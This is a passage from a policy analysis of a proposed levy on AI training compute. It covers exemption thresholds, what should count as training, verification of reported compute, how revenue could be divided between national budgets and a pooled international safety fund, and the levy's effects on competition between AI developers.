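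Which consideration should prevail depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues want the EU's legal threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. A levy meant mainly to raise money should also increase its allowance over time, since small developers contribute little revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to allow for changes to the metric as well as the number. That would be useful if training compute stopped being a reasonable guide to who creates the need for safety work.

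### Linking the threshold to the largest training run

Lawmakers could avoid frequent revisions by setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning test a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run so far. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models above it each year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% ranges are wide, from about 6 to 35 models, but the median shows no clear upward trend.

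The drawback is that a developer's bill depends on its competitors' compute. In the five-developer example, the allowance is one-tenth of A's yearly compute, or 200 units, so C owes $5 million. If A doubles its compute and C's stays the same, the allowance rises to 400 units and C owes nothing. Erben and colleagues think developers can estimate their own compute with confidence once they commit chips to a run, usually no more than two weeks before it starts, but C has no comparable way to estimate A's compute.

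Erben and colleagues also worry that leading developers could time their disclosures to shift the threshold. A levy reduces the incentive to exaggerate, because A would owe another $45 million if it claimed 1,000 units it hadn't used. But A would still gain by hiding compute, and its competitors would owe more as a result. If A reported only 1,000 units, the allowance would fall to 100 units, C's bill would double to $10 million and D would owe $0.5 million.

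Basing the threshold on older figures would make it predictable. The law could set the 2028 allowance at the size of the largest run of 2026, and the authority could publish the number during 2027. On the estimate in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, the allowance would be 300 units. If the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year, that would be about one-twelfth of the largest run in 2028. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, it would be about one-sixth, which is still a workable threshold.

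### What must count as training

**Failed runs.** A levy should count failed runs, because an inspector can see from chip records that the machines ran but can't easily tell why the developer stopped. If failed runs were left out, D could describe 20 of its 110 units as failed experiments and owe nothing. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments because they add to general knowledge instead of improving the final model, which makes sense when a regulator wants to judge one model's capabilities. Developers would pay little for time lost to faulty hardware, since frequent chip failures reduced efficiency by only an estimated 1% when Meta trained Llama 3.

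**Synthetic data.** Some developers use one model to write training material for another. Generating the material can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A levy that counted only the compute used for learning would have missed more than 99% of the total.

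The compute used to generate training data is hard to assign to a particular model. A developer may produce 100 answers and keep only the best, and other companies can reuse the data years later. Erben and colleagues would therefore exclude data that a developer could reuse elsewhere, but the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward a model's training compute. A levy on yearly compute avoids the need to trace data to a finished model, because it can charge whoever generates the data for training in the year they do so, including for the answers they throw away.

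**Fine-tuning.** Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the compute that went into the original model. They start from a published relationship in which a language model's prediction error falls as compute rises. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%, which is large enough to be statistically significant. The compute must then increase by a factor of

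0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute and many companies may fine-tune the same model. The 1% figure was reasonable in 2024, but the share has risen for some models. DeepSeek-R1's developers spent about 20% of its training compute on later stages, mainly to improve its reasoning.

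The 15% rule would be a poor fit for a levy. A developer with a 1,000-unit model could fine-tune it with 149 units, more than D uses all year, and owe nothing, but with 151 units it would owe $7.55 million. The yearly allowance already protects companies that make small changes to other people's models, so all fine-tuning can count without burdening them.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", saves up to about 90% of the compute needed for similar capabilities. They suggest lowering the legal threshold tenfold for such models, or covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold. The evidence behind the estimate varies widely. In one set of experiments the best students needed 60% less compute, while one model needed 98% less than its teacher. Some of the other examples compare model sizes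 rather than training compute.

If the levy covers unreleased models, a developer that trains both the teacher and the student has already paid for the teacher. Multiplying the student's bill by ten would charge twice for some of the same work. The levy would still miss the teacher's training compute if the teacher belongs to a company outside the levy or was trained before the levy began. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by charging for the compute a teacher uses to produce training material, but a developer that only sees another company's outputs may not know how much compute that took.

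**Inference in place of training.** Inference is the computation a model performs when it answers a question. By letting a smaller model work longer on each answer, a developer can sometimes match a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos give these approximate exchange rates:

| Task | Increase in compute per answer | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
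| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Adding the additional inference to the total would require converting it into training compute. That conversion is too uncertain for a bill, because the rate depends on the task and researchers didn't design the underlying experiments to measure it.

The levy would rarely be the reason for such a change. If B replaced its 1,000-unit model with a 10-unit one, it would save $45 million in levy and about $990 million in chip time, at $1 million a unit. It would then have to pay for much more computation with every answer. That would be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but perhaps not for a model that the company's own researchers use on a few valuable problems. Computation inside a training run, such as the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, should count, whatever the developer calls it.

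### Checking what developers report

Erben and colleagues found that chip-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that regulators use the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. If C's estimates are 300 and 420 units, C would owe $10 million on the lower figure, $16 million on the higher one and about $12.75 million on the mean of 355. Averaging works for a legal test with thresholds a factor of ten apart, but a levy should probably use audited chip records to set the bill and the parameter-based estimate to find suspicious returns.

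Exemptions for small items need the same caution. Erben and colleagues would not require developers to track in detail techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. For A, that could be almost 400 units, worth $20 million, or twice C's bill. A levy could let developers skip explaining what each technique does, as long as they include all the chip time in the total.

The levy base could also shrink if developers adopt experimental models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. For one such design, Erben and colleagues calculate that the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token could fall to 0.16. A's 2,000 units would then become about 53, and it would owe nothing. The 0.16 figure reflects energy use rather than the number of operations, so the law should state which operations it counts and how it weights each one. Alternatively, it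 could charge for chip-hours.

An authority can compare a developer's return with cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. These records give an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. They are less useful when the developer owns the data centre. About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so a European authority would also need help from other governments. To find unreported training, an authority could protect employees who report their employers and require chip sellers to disclose large orders.

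### Universities, open-weight models and safety research

Few universities could afford to use up an allowance of 100 units in a year, so a separate exemption would mostly help large research consortia. It would also give companies a reason to run commercial training through a university partner. If lawmakers want an exemption anyway, they could limit it to research where the university publishes the results and no company has an exclusive right to use them.

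The case for exempting open-weight models is stronger in one respect, because publishing the parameters lets other people study and adapt a model without paying to train another. But many of these models fall below the threshold anyway. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 units, and most companies that adapt such models use far less.

An exemption for larger open-weight models would be hard to justify in a safety levy, because a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it. A company could also easily exploit the exemption by training a large teacher model, publishing only a small student model and claiming that all the training was for an open model. A refund on publication would be worse, because it would pay developers to release models even when safety test results might be a reason to keep them private.

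An exemption for safety research is appealing because the levy is meant to fund that research. But chip records don't show which technique a developer was using, so developers might have to keep separate machines for exempt work. Some of this training also uses very little compute. Training Tülu 405B, a version of Llama, to give answers that evaluators preferred took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, on which the levy would be $25.

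Larger safety experiments could incur significant bills, particularly if researchers have to train big models to study how they fail. The fund could pay for those experiments with grants, so its staff would judge a specific proposal in advance instead of arguing with a developer afterwards about which part of a training run was for safety.

The table compares the main choices, assuming that no other rule closes the gap.

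| Threshold or exemption | Whom it spares | Likely avoidance or problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | Developers at or below the line | Stopping just short of the line, or choosing a low estimate |
| Allowance | Small developers entirely, and larger ones on their first units | Splitting a company to claim several allowances |
| Banded rate | Small developers, and medium-sized ones from the top rate | Splitting a company to avoid the top band |
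| Line for each model | Developers of many medium-sized models | Dividing work into several runs or combining models later |
| Line for each developer's yearly total | Developers with little training in total | Spreading a run over two years or between affiliates |
| Fixed FLOP line | Fewer developers each year as training grows | Pressure on lawmakers to raise the line |
| Line tied to the current largest run | Developers far behind the leader | Bills that change with a competitor's training or false reports |
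| Line tied to the largest run of two years earlier | Developers far behind the leader | A line that is too low or too high when growth changes |
| 15% rule for fine-tuning | Companies that make modest changes, including to very large models | Calling ordinary training "fine-tuning" |
| University exemption | Large academic projects | Commercial training through a university partner |
| Open-weight exemption | Companies that publish large models | Publishing a small model to exempt a large one |
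| Safety research exemption | Developers with expensive safety experiments | Describing product work as safety research |

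## Dividing the revenue between countries and a pooled fund

The threshold and the rate determine how much each developer owes, but governments still have to agree on who collects the money and how much of it goes into a pooled fund. The United States would currently collect most of the revenue under at least two of the three obvious rules for deciding who collects, so a pooled fund would depend heavily on one country.

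### Which country may collect

A government could charge for training done on its territory, training by companies based there, or the training of models sold there.

**Where the data centre stands.** Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the $150.5 million from the earlier allowance example were divided in those proportions, the United States would collect about $108 million, China $15 million and the rest of the world $27 million. These amounts are rough because companies use many of the chips to answer users' questions instead of training models. The American share is growing. It was 60% to 63% of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures.

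The split also depends on the unit of measurement. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average. If all chips were equally busy, a levy per chip-hour would give China almost twice the share that a levy per FLOP would. The number of data centres would be an even worse guide to computing power. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, which reports figures from Stanford's AI Index, lists 529 data centres in Germany and 449 in China.

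A host country can send inspectors to the machines, but other countries may have trouble checking the host's reports. Epoch AI's site-by-site database, *AI data centers*, covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

**Where the developer is based.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so a developer and its data centre can easily be in different countries. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, attributes nearly all frontier training compute to the United States and China. Under this rule, the $27 million for other countries would shrink to almost nothing. China would collect more than if revenue were divided by data centre location, because Chinese developers also use chips abroad over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How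 Much Compute Does China Have?* includes those chips in its estimate that China has computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, but gives that figure only to within a factor of ten.

The law would have to define a developer's home country. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Technology companies also move legal ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues point out, and a developer could do the same with a model. Treating the parent company's country as the home country would make this harder, but the UK would then collect nothing from DeepMind.

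Dividing the revenue by **where the developer sells the model** spreads it most widely, but an unreleased model has no sales, so no country could charge for its training. This rule also invites a dispute with the United States. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, which fell largely on American companies, the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw them. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist this pressure better than one country alone, and note that the EU passed its privacy law and the AI Act despite American opposition. But those laws regulate how companies behave, and a levy that takes money from American developers would be closer to the digital services taxes.

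In the earlier example, developers A, B, C and D owe $95 million, $45 million, $10 million and $0.5 million. A and B have their headquarters in country X, C in Y and D in Z. Suppose A does 40% of its training in a fourth country, W, which has cheap electricity and no developers, and D rents all its chips in X. B and C train in their home countries. Each developer makes 40% of its sales in X, 25% in Y, 10% in Z, 5% in W and 20% elsewhere.

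| Country | By developer's base | By data centre | By sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $140.0m | $102.5m | $60.2m |
| Y | $10.0m | $10.0m | $37.6m |
| Z | $0.5m | $0 | $15.1m |
| W | $0 | $38.0m | $7.5m |
| Elsewhere | $0 | $0 | $30.1m |

The table divides a single worldwide bill for each developer. If every country applied its own allowance, A could avoid the levy by spreading its training evenly over 20 countries, just as it could avoid a levy with a per-model threshold by splitting its runs. Countries that use different rules can also charge the same training twice. If X charged by headquarters and W by data centre, A would owe about $38 million more, unless X gave it credit for what it paid in W.

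A host country might also return the money to the developer. W could collect $38 million from A and give it back as cheaper electricity, so that A would pay nothing on net. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Gulf states are already courting developers with energy and capital. If 30% of the revenue went directly to a pooled fund, W would have only $26.6 million of levy money to return.

The developer's home country is probably the best collector for a safety levy. It can require one return covering all of the developer's training, including unreleased models, and the countries hosting the data centers can confirm the chip-hours. But collecting the levy there also concentrates the revenue the most, which makes the split harder to decide.

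### Four ways to split the money

The table shows four ways to divide the revenue. With headquarters-based collection, X receives $140 million, or 93% of the total. Phased pooling starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points a year until it reaches 30%. In the last row, X and Y each voluntarily contribute 1%.

| Method | X keeps | Y keeps | Z keeps | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooled share of 30% | $98.0m | $7.0m | $0.35m | $45.15m |
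| Phased pooling, first year | $133.0m | $9.5m | $0.48m | $7.53m |
| Direct payment of 30% to a fund | $98.0m | $7.0m | $0.35m | $45.15m |
| National retention with voluntary transfers | $138.6m | $9.9m | $0.50m | $1.50m |

**A fixed pooled share** is the simplest option to write into a treaty. The pool receives 30% of every developer's levy bill, so X supplies $42 million, Y $3 million and Z $150,000. X pays more only because its developers owe more. The fund still depends on each government to pass the money on, and a legislature that dislikes one of the fund's projects could withhold a payment.

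**Phased pooling** gives governments time to see how the fund spends small sums before they commit large ones. If revenue stayed constant, the pool in the example would receive $158 million over six years, compared with $271 million under a fixed 30%. Europe's bank fund used a timetable of this kind. An AI fund could do less research while the percentage was low, though the loss may be small at first because a new institution cannot hire dozens of specialists at once. If growth in training doubled revenue in the year the pooled share rose from 5% to 10%, contributions would quadruple to $30 million, so the treaty may need to limit contributions in dollars as well as set a percentage.

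**Direct payment** raises the same amount from the same companies. A would send the fund $28.5 million, B $13.5 million, C $3 million and D $150,000. The money would never enter a national budget, so a government that wanted to stop the payments would have to change the law or leave the treaty. As with the oil pollution funds, governments would still have to identify the payers and enforce payment.

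**National retention** needs no treaty, but each government has reason to let the others pay for research that everybody can read. Pooling does less to solve this problem when one country supplies most of the money. In the example, X pays 93 cents of every dollar in the pool, so the pool makes the research worthwhile for X only if a dollar of research is worth between 93 cents and $1 to X. Above $1, X would gain even by paying for the research alone, and below 93 cents, it would lose even with the others' help. If X instead paid 72%, the American share of AI compute, the range would widen to between 72 cents and $1.

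The pool is a good deal for Y, which pays less than 7 cents of each dollar in the pool. X needs another reason to join, such as something it cannot buy alone. That could be other countries' agreement to accept inspections.

Countries could also penalize those that stay out of the fund. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would check national AI rules, and a chip agreement under which countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. If countries also had to pay into the fund to import these chips, losing access to them would be a much stronger sanction than losing a share of published research. But this sanction would work mainly against countries that import chips. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips and whose money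 the fund would need most.

### Why a cap on one country's share would shrink the fund

A government in X's position might refuse to supply 93% of an international fund. The 1992 oil fund limited its largest contributor to 27.5% in its early years, and X could ask for the same. If k is the highest share X may supply and O is what the other countries pay, the pool P is

P = O / (1 − k)

Y and Z pay $3.15 million at the 30% rate. If X's share of the pool is capped at 27.5%, that $3.15 million makes up the other 72.5%. The pool is therefore about $4.3 million, of which X supplies $1.2 million.

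| Highest share X may supply | X pays | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $42.0m | $45.15m |
| 90% | $28.35m | $31.5m |
| 75% | $9.45m | $12.6m |
| 50% | $3.15m | $6.3m |
| 27.5% | $1.19m | $4.34m |

The oil fund kept its income by charging companies in other countries more, but X's partners, Y and Z, could not do that. To keep the pool at $45.15 million, they would have to supply $32.7 million, more than three times what they collect from the levy. Even if they contributed all of it, the pool would reach only $14.5 million.

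The problem would be less extreme with today's distribution of compute, but still severe. If countries contributed in proportion to the AI compute they host and every country joined, a 27.5% cap on the United States would cut the pool to 39% of its uncapped size. If China stayed out, the cap would cut it to 28%.

Besides saving X money, a cap keeps the fund from depending on X by making it small from the start. Without a cap, the fund would lose 93% of its income if X left, so X could greatly influence its decisions by threatening to leave. X and its partners could instead agree on a ceiling in dollars. Alternatively, X could spend most of its $42 million through its own research agency, on priorities agreed with the others, and publish the results. X would then control the payments and still fund the research, but Y and Z would have to trust X to keep its word.

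### What each level is better placed to buy

**National testing bodies.** Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, staff with security clearance, and close contact with the government's intelligence agencies and regulators, which are good reasons to keep the money for testing at home. Existing budgets are small. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress in July would have given it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the need was closer to $100 million.

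Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That implies the UK institute has a budget of just under $60 million a year. No intergovernmental fund for AI safety appears to have published a budget.

In the example, X keeps $98 million after pooling 30%, which would nearly cover the budget Obernolte wants for CAISI. Y keeps $7 million, less than CAISI gets now, and Z keeps $350,000, which might pay for one or two specialists. Z could not afford a testing body even if it kept its whole $500,000.

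The best testers may also not be where most developers are. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several recent models list multiple weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. If developers' home countries kept all the levy money, little of it would reach the UK institute for this work. A pooled fund could pay the institute to test models on behalf of several governments.

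**Shared research.** Methods for testing AI are still immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that changing how evaluators phrase their questions can significantly alter a model's results. It also discusses a proposal for more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether people without expertise could create a biological weapon with a model's help. One careful trial could inform every government. A pooled fund could keep countries from duplicating such work, but so could a simple agreement between national institutes on who studies what.

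International verification lets one country check another's claims about AI development. Money from a single country is least useful here, because a rival would have little reason to trust equipment that the country designed and controlled alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, which could reveal how hard a data centre is working without disclosing its calculations. It also describes a neutral data centre that countries could build and guard together. Some of these tools would help to administer the levy, since the board thinks inspectors can verify, now or in the near future, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and answering questions.

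The cost is very uncertain. For verification built into the chips, the most optimistic experts expect development to take two years and tens of millions of dollars before production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible to build a system that rivals could trust. The hypothetical pool would raise $90 million in two years, which would be enough if the optimists were right. If the pessimists were right, the money would be better spent on other methods, so the fund should finance prototypes and independent attempts to defeat them before it buys equipment in bulk.

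**Help for countries without laboratories.** Irwin and colleagues use the term "Compute South" for countries that have to rent advanced chips from abroad. A pooled fund could pay to train these countries' officials to investigate incidents and test models in local languages. Belfield's proposed agency would also promote research, access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. That might persuade more countries to join, but spending on wider access would leave less money for safety. Fixing the percentage spent on each purpose, as WHO's influenza scheme does, would limit this conflict.

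Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review include a joint international laboratory that would develop the most powerful models itself. A levy of this size could not pay for such a laboratory, because the yearly pool would cover less than half of one training run of 10^26 FLOP at the 2024 estimate of $100 million per run.

### When levy money replaces existing budgets

When a levy brings in $10 million for AI safety, the finance ministry may cut $10 million from the ordinary budget for the same work, leaving total spending unchanged. This risk is greatest where the existing budget is large compared with the levy income. If Y already spent $60 million a year on AI safety, its government could offset all $7 million of its levy income by cutting that budget by about 12%. If X already spent $10 million, it could cut the whole budget and its $98 million of levy income would still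 raise total spending by $88 million.

The usual protection is a "maintenance of effort" rule, under which a public body receives levy money only if the government keeps its own spending at the previous level. The baseline could be the average of the last three years, adjusted for inflation. For CAISI, the rule would protect about $10 million a year, but not any increase that Congress might otherwise have made. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know what the centre would need. If a levy supplied that money, lawmakers might never reconsider the increase, and auditors could not show that they would have done so without the levy.

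Recent American budgets also show that ordinary funding is exposed to politics with or without a levy. In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting $993 million from NIST, the agency that contains CAISI, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. Congress had largely ignored earlier proposals of this kind. The administration said it was targeting diversity and climate programmes, so the proposal offers little evidence about whether new levy money would displace old spending, but it does show why a research body might want more than one source of income.

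A pooled fund could reward governments for spending more of their own money by matching each dollar above the baseline. But this would favour rich countries, which can more easily afford the extra spending. Z could receive grants without a matching requirement, since it has almost no existing budget to cut.

### Votes and secrets

If votes followed contributions, X would hold 93% of them and the others would have no say. With one vote per country, Y and Z could together direct $45 million while supplying $3.15 million of it, and X would probably not join. A compromise could distribute half the votes equally and half by contribution, giving X 63%, Y 20% and Z 17%. Under a simple majority X would still decide everything alone, but under a two-thirds majority it would need the support of at least one other country. Y and Z could then block a proposal together but could not pass one against X.

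Governments could vote on the total budget and its division between purposes, and leave the choice of projects to a scientific panel whose members they appoint for fixed terms. That would make it harder for a government to punish researchers for inconvenient findings. In 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. An international fund with one dominant contributor could face similar pressure, even if that contributor had no formal right to choose its staff.

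Publishing what each country pays could reveal how much compute individual companies use, which may be confidential. C is the only developer in Y that owes the levy, and Y pays $3 million into the pool. Anybody who knows that the pool receives 30% of the revenue can work out that C owes $10 million. At $50,000 a unit, that means C used 200 units above its allowance, or 300 in total. X has two developers, so its $42 million payment reveals only their combined compute, though A could subtract its own figure to learn B's. The fund could publish the total immediately and hold back national figures for two or three years, by which time they would be less useful to competitors.

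Military rivals may reject inspections because, the UN board warns, even basic information about the location and capacity of computers can reveal strategic secrets. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, could partly address this by letting a developer and an evaluator run agreed code on private data so that each learns only the result. In a model test, the developer would keep its model secret and the evaluator its questions. The board does not expect this to withstand every attack by a state. The fund needs only one number per developer to send a bill, and it should therefore keep that information separate from the much more sensitive information inspectors might need to verify a treaty.

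### The case for keeping the money and the case for pooling it

National retention can begin as soon as one legislature acts. The stalled shipping fund shows how long an international agreement can take, and a testing institute that needs staff this year cannot wait for one. Voters can also hold their own government responsible for how it spends the money. In its best form, the law would also require the country to publish its research, let allied institutes use its testing tools, and pay foreign testers when they are better qualified. The country might do all this out of self-interest, because its own population would receive much of the benefit.

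The case for a pooled fund is that it could provide things a single country cannot, however much that country spends. Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons to prefer international agreements to domestic regulation alone: the harms cross borders, competition between states can lead them to neglect safety, and checking compliance will probably require cooperation because the supply of AI hardware is global. A common fund could pay for inspectors who don't work for any single government and for testing in countries with no developers. It would also limit how much levy money a host country could return to developers, and keep some research going if one government lost interest.

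These arguments support pooling money for verification and help to poorer countries more strongly than they support pooling a fixed 30% of all revenue. Countries can keep control of ordinary research if the results are public. In the three-country example, a 10% share would raise $15 million a year, enough to start building prototypes and testing them against attacks. X would supply $14 million of this and keep $126 million. Governments could agree in advance to raise the share if the prototypes worked, since they would then know what they were paying for.

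## How a compute levy would affect competition

A levy on training compute would cost some developers more than others. An exemption threshold would favour new developers over established ones, a charge on cloud bills would favour companies that own their chips, and a national levy would favour developers in countries without one. Competition also affects safety, because developers in a close race may cut corners.

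### Entrants and incumbents

In the earlier examples, a unit is 10^24 FLOP, each developer's first 100 units are exempt, and the levy is $50,000 on each further unit. If the chip time for a unit costs $1 million, the levy adds nothing to the training costs of a developer that uses 100 units. It adds 3.3% at 300 units, 4.5% at 1,000 and 4.75% at 2,000. An entrant therefore has a small cost advantage over an incumbent, which shrinks as the entrant grows. The exemption saves a developer at most $5 million a year, which is unlikely to offset an incumbent's advantages in customers, data and staff.

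The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues the opposite in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, saying that higher costs would discourage companies from adopting AI, particularly smaller ones with fewer resources. But an allowance exempts nearly all of those companies from a training levy, so they would pay only if large developers raised their prices. If developer A, which owes $95 million, had sales of $20 billion and passed on the whole levy, its prices would rise by about 0.5%.

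Lawmakers could instead exempt companies for their first few years. Chicago did this in 2016 for its tax on the remote use of other companies' computers. The Chicago Department of Finance's *Nonpossessory Computer Leases* (2015) defines a small new business as one with less than $25 million in yearly receipts that has operated for under 60 months. The city combines the receipts of companies in the same group. It also counts the time a similar predecessor was in business, so owners can't renew the exemption by founding a new company.

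If a new-company exemption period starts when a business receives its first income, a laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money and remain exempt for as long as it had no sales. A compute levy that exempts new companies should instead start the period at the first large training run.

### Stopping just below the line

Economists call it "bunching" when unusually many firms report a size just below a threshold. The UK's value-added tax (VAT) encourages bunching because it has a cliff threshold. A business with taxable sales of more than £90,000 a year must charge VAT on all of them. A plumber who crossed the line without raising prices would owe a sixth of the price of every job in VAT, minus the VAT paid on materials.

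Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024), in *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold*, measured how the UK's VAT registration threshold affects firms' growth. The government has changed the threshold several times, so the same sales figure was close to it in some years and well below it in others. By comparing firms of the same size in different years, they found that yearly growth in sales slowed by about one percentage point near the threshold. Firms didn't grow faster after crossing it to make up for the delay. Growth in their costs slowed in a similar way, which suggests that they did less business and weren't just hiding sales. Firms that had registered for VAT voluntarily showed no slowdown.

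AI developers plan the size of a training run in advance, so they can keep it within a levy's exemption threshold. Suppose developers cut their training by 1% for every 1% increase in its price, and the levy applies to all of a developer's compute once it uses more than 100 units. Any developer that would otherwise use between 100 and about 139 units then does better to stop at 100. For example, a developer that would otherwise use 110 units gives up a net benefit of about $0.5 million to avoid a levy of more than $5 million.

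With an allowance, only developers that would otherwise use between 100 and 105 units stop at the threshold. Those that would use more still use slightly less than they would without a levy, but they have no reason to cut their compute by a quarter. An allowance is therefore much better for entrants that are about to become serious competitors.

### Developers that own chips and developers that rent them

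Chicago's tax shows how rates can rise when a government taxes cloud computing instead of training. The tax covers processing power that customers rent remotely. The rate for cloud products was 5.25% in 2016. According to EY's *Chicago FY26 budget bill increases various taxes* (2026), it rose from 11% to 15% in January 2026, and the city cannot raise it again before 2028.

A developer based in Chicago that rents $100 million of computing power would owe $15 million in lease tax, while one that uses its own chips would owe none. The tax also doesn't apply to leases between members of the same related group, according to the City of Chicago's *Tax Rulings*. A laboratory inside a large technology company could therefore use that company's cloud service without paying the tax, while an independent laboratory would owe 15% tax on renting the same chips.

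The table compares a developer that rents 100 units of compute for $100 million with one that gets the same amount from its own chips for $70 million. It leaves out any allowance.

| Charge | Renter's total cost | Owner's total cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $70m | $30m |
| 5% of cloud bills | $105m | $70m | $35m |
| 5% of each developer's computing costs | $105m | $73.5m | $31.5m |
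| $50,000 per unit | $105m | $75m | $30m |

If a developer that owns its chips and one that rents them do the same amount of training, a charge per FLOP adds the same amount to each one's costs, so the owner keeps its existing advantage. A levy set as a percentage of computing costs requires the authority to decide what a company's own chips cost it each year, which depends on how quickly they lose value. A tax on cloud computing would affect many of the companies that compete with the largest technology groups, because most frontier developers rent at least some of their chips.

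If cloud companies collect the levy, they need to know which customers will resell the chip time. Chicago exempts customers that rent computing power to lease it to others, which prevents the city from taxing the same hour twice.

### Who bears the cost when chips are scarce

When cloud companies can't get more chips, they can't respond to a levy by supplying less, so they bear part of the cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites a filing in which Anthropic says demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. Anthropic also describes its compute as a single pool that it can move between research and customers, so if a levy covers only training, chips can move from training to serving customers.

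Suppose chips rent for $4 an hour and developers use 40% of them for training. A levy adds 26 cents per hour of training, but total spending on training, including the levy, doesn't change, and neither does total spending on other uses. If the number of chips is fixed, the rental price falls to $3.90. Training costs $4.16 an hour with the levy, so developers bear 16 cents of it and chip owners bear 10 cents. The share of chips used for training falls to about 38.5%, and companies that rent chips to serve customers save 10 cents an hour.

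If the levy applied to every use of the chips, the rental price would fall by the full 26 cents. In both cases the effect would fade as lower rental prices discouraged investment in new data centres. A developer with a fixed-price contract would also bear the whole levy until the contract ended.

Large companies have passed on taxes that depend on their sales. When the UK introduced a 2% digital services tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a 2% surcharge to advertising served in the UK, according to Townhall's *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an opinion article against such taxes. A training levy would affect prices less directly. Selling more access to a trained model doesn't increase the levy, so the developer has little reason to raise its prices in response. Customers could still pay more later if the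 levy led developers to train fewer models and so weakened competition.

### Moving training abroad

ITIF expects a compute tax to send investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, without slowing AI development worldwide. It notes that developers have already started looking for data centre sites abroad as American state and federal policymakers resist building at home. ITIF gives no estimate of how much training a tax would move. Faivre and Cen also warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for low-tax jurisdictions and move computation offshore.

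If the levy depended on a data centre's location, the incentive to build elsewhere could be substantial. At the base rate, the levy comes to about 26 cents per hour for one Nvidia B200 chip. If the chip and its share of the servers and cooling draw 2 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs 16 cents an hour. Developers that already choose sites for their cheap electricity would therefore also consider the levy when deciding where to build.

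But building elsewhere takes time. A cluster of 500,000 such chips needs 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and few countries have that much spare power near a suitable site. American export rules also restrict where the most advanced chips can go. The delay can cost more than the levy. If A earns $20 billion a year and loses 6% of one month's revenue because a new model is late, that loss would cancel the $95 million it saved by moving.

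These obstacles are weaker for a developer that already has large data centres in several countries. Without building new ones, it could train models in a country that has no levy and use its chips at home to answer customers' questions. A levy based on where a developer has its headquarters prevents this, because the developer owes the same amount wherever it trains and could avoid the levy only by moving its headquarters.

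Foreign competitors could gain even if no developer moved abroad. If the levy adds 5% to the cost of training, a developer in a country without a levy has that much more to spend on its next model. But training is only part of a developer's costs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the share were exactly 73% and all of it were subject to a 5% levy, the laboratory's total compute costs would rise by about 3.7%.

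### Charging models where they are sold

A country could try to remove this advantage by charging foreign developers when they sell access to their models there. Irwin and colleagues recommend collecting their token tax at the point of sale because moving a data centre then doesn't change the tax owed. They rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a FLOP tax, though these ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

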